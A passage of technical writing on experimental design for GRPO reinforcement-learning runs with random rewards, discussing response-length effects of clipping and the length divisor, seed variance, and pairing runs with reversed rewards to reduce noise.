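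A fall in length would have the same possible causes, plus one that the experimenters should check first. If responses cut off at the token limit automatically get a reward of 0, training would favour short responses, as it does in a constant-reward run. The experimenters should also measure length separately for responses with code, responses without code, and repetitive responses, because a change in the proportions of these types can look like a general pressure on length.

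If average length stayed the same, that would rule out a large effect of clipping at those settings and for that starting model. It would not rule out a large effect of GRPO's length divisor when a program checks the answers. The divisor lengthens wrong responses because training repeatedly penalizes the policy for the same kinds of response. Random rewards penalize different responses each time, so the divisor could have no average effect here.

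A single run can't distinguish any of these outcomes from chance. If final lengths vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the average of 16 runs has a standard error of 25 tokens, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 35. Even with 16 runs each, a 50-token difference between training with and without clipping would be inconclusive.

Pairing the runs could reduce this noise. Each run would be matched with a second that starts from the same model and the same first batch of responses, but with every reward reversed. The advantages in that batch would be exactly opposite, so averaging the two results would cancel the random part of the first update. Later batches would differ because the two policies would no longer be the same. The cancellation should last longer with fixed sets of responses like those of Mao and colleagues, which would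 make any effect of clipping easier to see.
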